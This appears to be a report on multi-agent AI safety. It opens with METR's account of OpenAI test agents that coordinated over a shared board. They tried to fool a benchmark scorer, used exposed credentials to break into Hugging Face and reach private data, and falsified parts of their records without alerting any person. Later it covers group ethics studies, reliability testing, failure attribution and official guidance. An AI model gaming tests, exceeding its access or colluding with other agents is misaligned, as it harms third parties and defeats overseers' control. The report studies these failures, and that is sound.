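The agents mainly tried to fool the program that scored the test. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would examine their records and reject codes obtained this way. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around it. They shared discoveries quickly on the message board, but this did not correct their mistake.

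The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer one with a larger budget, which then gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agents created mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, as in protocols for the Byzantine generals problem. The rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

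On July 10, an agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The next morning it got into part of the company's systems, and hundreds of agents switched to this project. About 700 took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand. The agents reached private data. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

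### Why they joined, and what remains unclear

METR used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
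| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' main motive was therefore usually to pass the test, although many had no clear idea how the attack would help. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

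Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, though one agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative. Agents considered alerting a person in only three to six cases, and none did so.

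The conclusions anyone can draw from the records are limited because there were so many that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it misled the investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record as a test.

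About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not question. The investigation did not cover how the model's training led to this behavior, nor did it cover the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents joined in because they had learned in training to collaborate with other agents.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

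Anderson concludes that safety often does not compose, meaning that a group can be unsafe even if each member is safe alone. The July incident is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the agents involved were not shown to be safe alone.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the agents could do. According to Anderson, it had disabled monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The filters that normally block such activity were off for GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR thinks they would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Most agents were also already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board. The 1,200 participants were a small minority of the agents launched, so the 90% that joined the attack do not represent agents in general.

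The incident better supports two narrower conclusions. Running agents on separate computers doesn't isolate them if they share a service, and agents that already misbehave can do much more together than they can alone. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even long-running single agents probably would not have reached.

Contact between agents could matter even if it left each agent's own inclinations unchanged. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting an attack. If they are isolated, an average of about one starts an attack. If they share a message board and 90% join whatever attack one of them starts, there is a 70% chance that more than 1,000 take part. Testing the agents in isolation would give the same 1-in-1,000 rate in both cases.

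Agents built on models other than OpenAI's have also made unsanctioned contact. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 agents using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. This also happened during cybersecurity testing, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 supports the broader claim more directly. A hacking group had used Claude for espionage by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless and giving them to different agents. The monitoring failed because the harm was visible only when the tasks were viewed together. The job queue has the same structure, since 2.4 million individually harmless requests can together block a system.

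In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of agents built on the same model. The work consisted of ten consulting assignments, based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law, and two software tasks. One software task was to recommend news articles when false stories attract more views. The other was to decide, on a limited budget, which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

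With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' consulting proposals scored 2.9 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.3 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

The records suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow part of the job, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical limits that weren't in their instructions. When an agent raised a concern, the others sometimes stopped emailing that agent and finished the work without it.

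The gap depends on the model and the task. With Opus 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in news recommendation. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT models, partly because GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone. A group of safe agents can therefore still be unsafe, though groups don't always behave worse than their members.

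Training may not fix this easily, because a change that prevents one failure can encourage another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes the agents deferred to other agents in July partly because they had been trained to work under an orchestrator. Training them to stick to their own task would make them harder to recruit, but more likely to fight when another agent's orders conflict with theirs.

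## Testing and forecasting group behaviour as numbers grow

A group can fail even when each member behaves well alone, so developers have to test the group itself and retest it whenever they change the model, instructions or number of agents. The least demanding method is to run the same group many times and count the failures. More demanding methods deliberately disturb the group, add agents, or reconstruct what went wrong in a failed run.

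### How many runs are enough

Suppose the company runs its five agents 25 times on the same three bids, and they choose an acceptable supplier every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 25 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁵. This chance is 5% when *p* is 11.3%, so at 95% confidence the company can rule out only failure rates above about 11%. For *n* clean runs the limit is

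p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The table shows the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

| Runs | If none failed | If one failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Comparing two designs takes even more runs. If one committee is right 90% of the time and another 95%, the company needs about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI ran its group of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem only once, and a single success is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%.

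These limits hold only for the conditions of the test. Three hundred runs without a failure on the same three bids are little evidence of how the agents will handle next month's bids. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, notes that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and the judge used for scoring.

### What to record besides success

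Agents can choose supplier B in two runs but check the freight charge in only one of them. Rabanser and colleagues use 12 measures for single agents that detect such differences by comparing which actions an agent took in each run, in what order, and at what cost. A developer could apply most of these measures to a group by treating it as one agent. The single agents in their study tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose only slightly.

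The study ran each task five times, which can make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. The study's consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. When *p* is estimated from *K* runs, chance raises the expected score by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

A developer may also want to know whether a group's confidence distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, but they had become better at separating successes from failures only on customer-service tasks, not on general-assistance tasks.

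Faulty answer keys can distort these measurements. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, measured calibration improved markedly, because some confident, correct answers had been marked wrong.

The overall score leaves out safety. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

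### Rewording the task and breaking parts of it

Repeated runs under fixed conditions don't show how a group performs when a request is reworded or a tool fails. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each task and, in a separate test, made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Robustness is the success rate under the disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If success falls from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9. Most models handled failing tools well, but several lost accuracy when only the wording changed.

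In a group, the faulty part can be a member. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems of two to five agents, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They did this in two ways:

- They had a model rewrite one agent's instructions so that it kept its job but introduced mistakes that others would find hard to notice.
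- They intercepted an agent's messages and had a model put errors into a fifth of the lines.

Rewriting an agent's instructions is closer to what a hostile agent would do than intercepting messages, but it gives the tester less control. GPT-3.5 agents sometimes lost track of their orders to make mistakes, especially after other agents asked them to fix their work. GPT-4o followed the orders better, and with it, rewriting instructions lowered scores by 18.2 points out of 100, while intercepting messages lowered them by 11.3. A test can therefore make a group look safer than it is if the faulty agent doesn't reliably follow its orders.

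On average, groups lost 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat groups where agents talk as equals, and 23.7 in chains where each agent passes its work to the next. The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors.

These figures are weaker evidence for hierarchies than they look, because each structure had only two systems. One of the two chains and one of the two flat groups only wrote code, while both hierarchies did all four tasks. Faults reduced performance on code by 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for mathematics, 5.4 for judging texts and 4.7 for translation. The difference in tasks may therefore explain part of the gap between structures.

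Huang and colleagues think that hierarchies did well because the agent at the top saw several versions of each answer. If so, the protection comes from having more than one agent do the same work, and a company whose orchestrator gives each bid to a different agent would not have that protection. When Chataigner and colleagues planted a biased answer at the centre of a star network, it spread to many of the outer agents. A hierarchy may therefore be less resilient when the faulty agent is at the top than when it is further down.

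Telling every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector that corrected messages both helped the weaker systems. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. In a few cases the injected errors raised scores, by up to 12.1% when a pair of GPT-3.5 debaters and a judge compared texts. This is a reason to look at several tasks before deciding that a fault is harmless.

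A fault test measures resistance only to the faults its designer thought of. Xie and colleagues found that a false claim stated on its own often had little effect, while the same kind of claim presented as company policy corrupted most results.

Testing many conditions separately takes many runs. If the company wants to test 20 wordings, five positions for a faulty agent and four group sizes, it has 400 combinations. Checking that each one fails less than 1% of the time would take about 120,000 runs. The company could instead do 300 runs, choosing a combination at random for each. If none failed, the average failure rate across the combinations would be below about 1%, but a single combination could still fail every time.

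### Why one group size is not enough

A developer who tests five agents and plans to run 500 has to assume that the larger group will behave similarly. Earlier experiments give reason to doubt this. De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of GPT-4o agents stopped agreeing at about 80 agents. In experiments by Flint and colleagues, the size at which populations always chose the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

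A better method is to test groups of increasing size, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, and to predict each result from the smaller groups before running the next test. A wrong prediction at 40 is a reason to doubt any forecast for 500. A correct one supports the forecast, but that support weakens as the gap between the tested and planned sizes grows.

Rare behavior is hard to find in small groups. Suppose each agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something that wrecks the run. A hundred test runs with ten agents each have about a 10% chance of showing the problem even once. In a group of 10,000, it would appear in 63% of runs.

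Researchers can replace live agents with a stand-in that needs less compute, such as Flint and colleagues' table of probabilities. They can check the stand-in against live agents' individual answers or against the outcomes of live groups. Checking it against group outcomes matters because small errors in individual answers can add up in a group.

In a majority vote, a small error in the stand-in matters more as the group grows. Suppose live agents each independently choose B over A 51% of the time, but the stand-in chooses B 50% of the time. The simulation would then give B a 50% chance of winning with any odd number of agents. The live group would choose B in 58% of votes with 101 agents, 74% with 1,001 and 98% with 10,001.

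The check therefore needs more live answers as the group grows. A thousand answers measure a probability near 50% to within about three percentage points, and getting within one point takes about 10,000. Flint and colleagues took their table directly from the model's scores, so it has no sampling error, but their check of 1,000 live answers per history would usually miss a one-point difference.

Extrapolation also fails if agents behave differently because the group is larger. In Baumann and Starnini's network, agents responded differently to 2 of 10 contacts than to 20 of 100, although both are 20%. A table built from small groups has no entries for what agents read in large ones. A forecast can also fail when the agents use a new model. Kim and colleagues' equation, for example, failed to pick the best kind of team for newer models.

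### Proving a property for every size

Engineers can sometimes avoid testing large groups of simple robots. In model checking, a program goes through every situation a system could reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. This does not work directly on a swarm because the number of situations grows too fast. If each robot has four possible states, a group of three has 64 combinations and a group of 20 has about a trillion.

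Parameterised model checking tests whether a property holds for groups of every size at once. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed such methods for multi-agent systems, including robot swarms. Some sets of rules have a cutoff size. If a property is proved for groups up to that size, it also holds for all larger groups.

Take robots that each have a lamp, which starts dark. A robot can change its state only once:

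- A dark robot may turn red at any time.
- A dark robot that sees a red robot may turn blue.
- A dark robot that sees a blue robot may shut down.

The designer wants to know whether any robot can shut down. A single robot can only turn red. With two robots, one can turn red and the other blue, but then no dark robot is left to shut down. With three, the third can see the blue lamp and shut down, so tests with only one or two robots would miss the problem.

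Checking three robots also shows whether a shutdown is possible in any larger swarm. If a robot shuts down in a swarm of a million, it must have seen a blue robot, and the first robot to turn blue must have seen a red one. Those three could have done the same without the other 999,997, so if a shutdown is impossible with three robots, it is also impossible with a million.

Suppose the designer changes the second rule so that a dark robot turns blue only when it sees a robot that has shut down. A program checks the 64 combinations for three robots and finds no way to reach a shutdown. The cutoff is still three because one robot in each state is enough to trigger any rule. The new design is therefore safe at every size.

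This argument works because the robots are interchangeable, have only a few states, and react to whether they can see a certain lamp rather than to how many they can see. Majority rules depend on numbers, so they need other arguments. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can answer such questions for every possible set of rules. The example also covers only what can happen, so proving that a swarm picks the better site at least 95% of the time would require a model of the probabilities.

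Language-model agents meet almost none of these conditions. An agent's state includes the text it has read, and 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^5,000 different texts. Nobody can write down the rule that leads from one text to the next. At any temperature above zero, the model also gives every token some chance, so an agent could write almost any text.

Engineers can still verify the ordinary code around the agents. The company could have a program that places at most one order for each part, and prove that this limit holds whatever the agents write and however many there are. The program would prevent double orders, but it could still order from the wrong supplier.

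### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When a run fails, developers want to know which agent to fix, but reading the logs by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which is the earliest step where correcting the mistake would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their first judgements.

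Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps. A model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, and reading step by step was best for naming the step. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

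*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models: Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) used 220 other failures and recorded what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

| Study | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
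| Zhang and colleagues | Short and long, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Short (9 steps on average), newer models | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Long (29 steps on average), newer models | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Newer models are clearly better, but they still get the step wrong on most long logs. The long-log results are also uncertain, because they come from only 28 logs and the best and worst of the five models differ by four logs.

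Companies should store what each agent read as well as what it wrote, because this makes failures easier to trace. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the share of failures traced to the correct step fell from 30% to 17%. They estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' collection cannot be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone.

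Specialized training may help too. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B together with the software around it. On the failures from Chen and colleagues, the trained model named the right agent 14 percentage points more often than the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A model's internal activity may also contain more of the relevant information than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier picked the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model's answers were right at most 14% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals.

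### What these scores are worth

A simple shortcut can score highly at finding the step where a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always choosing the last step was right 67–96% of the time on three sets of failed customer-service runs. Most of those agents had given up, and the step labelled as the failure was the one where they did so. On Zhang and colleagues' logs, the best rule of this kind finds the right step in 16% of short logs and 12% of long ones. With GPT-4o, the best of the three methods found the right step in 8.8% of long logs, and a combination of two methods reached 12.3%, about the same as the rule. The newer models score well above it.

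*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes an even easier shortcut in one set of runs where researchers had inserted the errors. No reasoning followed the inserted error, so choosing the last step that contained reasoning found it 99.7% of the time. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. The method in *ReCast* (2026) found the right step in 84% of failures in one collection, but in only 27% and 36% of failures from two multi-agent systems that Chen and colleagues studied.

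Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame when a group decision fails. Suppose agent 3 leaves freight out of its summary and agent 5, whose job is to check the summary, misses the omission. Agent 3 made the decisive mistake under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues' definition picks out agent 5 instead, because the group could still have recovered until agent 5 missed the omission. If two agents independently make mistakes that would each ruin the decision, no single step is decisive, because correcting only one of them would not save the decision.

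*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis works, without using labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the situation just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times as a control. If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five with the old, the diagnosis scores 60 points.

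The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on 62 failures, and none of the models succeeded on five of them. A control run without help is needed because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway. The tests used single agents in a simulated shop, which the software could restore exactly to an earlier state. Restoring an earlier state is much harder when a group of agents sends emails or shares a server with other users.

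A model that is good at explaining failures may still be bad at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs as they happened, with one chance to replace an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures after a run had ended, but the worst of the five at stopping them during a run.

Someone also has to notice a failure before tracing it, and agents can fail with a polite message and no error. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that compares an agent's internal activity with that of successful runs. Suppose it is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of successful runs. If 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of its alarms would be real, and if 1% fail, only 6% would be. Such a monitor is useful for choosing which runs a person reads first.

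Identifying which agent caused a failure is more reliable across many failures than for a single one. In one system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A company with 50 failed purchases could use these methods to decide which agent's instructions to rewrite first.

### When more players make forecasts harder

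These tests help to forecast a group only if its behaviour is regular enough. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) shows that a group's behaviour can be too irregular to forecast even when every player follows a known rule with no randomness.

In their model, *p* players repeatedly play a game in which each has *N* possible actions. Every player keeps a score *Qᵢ* for each action *i* and chooses that action with probability

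xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βQₖ)

This is the formula by which a language model's software picks a token, with β in place of 1/T. After every round, the player updates each score:

new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + the average payoff of action i against the others' current choices

The number α is the rate at which players forget. If α is 0.1, a payoff from seven rounds ago counts about half as much as the latest one. The researchers drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed. They also varied how closely the players' interests aligned, from games where one player's gain is always the others' loss to games where everyone receives the same payoff.

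When players forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs, their choices settle into one steady pattern. When they have long memories and respond strongly, players with shared interests settle into one of many possible patterns, so the outcome is stable but hard to predict, while players with opposed interests often never settle, and their choices become chaotic.

Adding players shrinks the range of settings that lead to a single steady pattern, and that range vanishes as the number of players goes to infinity. In zero-sum games, two players behave chaotically only in the limiting case of extremely long memory, while three or more do so over a range of settings.

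Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If an error in measuring the starting point doubles every ten rounds, an error of 0.1% reaches 10% after about 66 rounds. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately adds only about 33 rounds. The growth rate λ that Shimao and colleagues estimated in committees is a rough measure of how quickly such errors grow, although they did not establish that their committees were chaotic. Even in a chaotic system, how often each action occurs over a long period may be predictable.

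The evidence on games with many players is mainly mathematical and assumes that each player has very many actions. Simulations soon become impossible as players are added, because a game with ten players and ten actions each already has 100 billion payoffs. The model also describes most language-model agents poorly, because they don't keep a score for every action and rarely play games with random payoffs.

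The model of Sanders and colleagues is still a useful contrast to the naming game, where larger populations became more predictable. Agents in the naming game were interchangeable and all gained from matching each other, so random variations averaged out. In the Sanders model, every player has its own payoffs, so each new player adds new interests for the others to respond to. A developer should therefore ask how the agents' goals fit together before assuming that a larger group will be easier to forecast.

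### What official guidance asks for

No single method is enough, so Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise companies to combine several in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do, using simulations, data from real use, comparison with a baseline, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses. Confidence should grow as different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

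The company could start with invented bids, then have the agents judge past purchases whose results it knows. Next, the agents could advise a human buyer, and only later place small orders themselves. The report lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues go a little further and suggest that organizations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a restricted trial.

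Developers' published work only partly matches this advice. Anthropic's trials of August 2026 resemble the early stages, since they took place in simulated markets and on contained computers, often with hundreds of runs. In the trial of agents with incompatible orders, each model had 120 runs. If none had failed, that would have been enough to rule out a failure rate above about 2.5%. The game-building trial also varied the number of agents from 10 to 80.

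OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July went almost straight to tens of thousands of agents, with reduced safeguards. A smaller first stage might still have missed the problem, because a single agent's request for help started the message board, and a few dozen agents might never have made such a request. Reading the agents' shared files before each increase in numbers would have been a better safeguard than a small trial alone.

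The second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), was published through Australia's AI Safety Institute and deals with agents from different organizations. It distinguishes groups that one organization controls, groups that share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. It lists evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

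Most of the methods in this section require control that the company has only over the first kind of group. It can rerun its own five agents, replace one with a saboteur and keep full records. It can't do this when suppliers A, B and C send their own agents to negotiate. It can practise with imitations of the suppliers' agents, but these might behave differently from the real ones, as researchers' stand-ins might, and the company can't check them against the live agents until the real negotiation begins.
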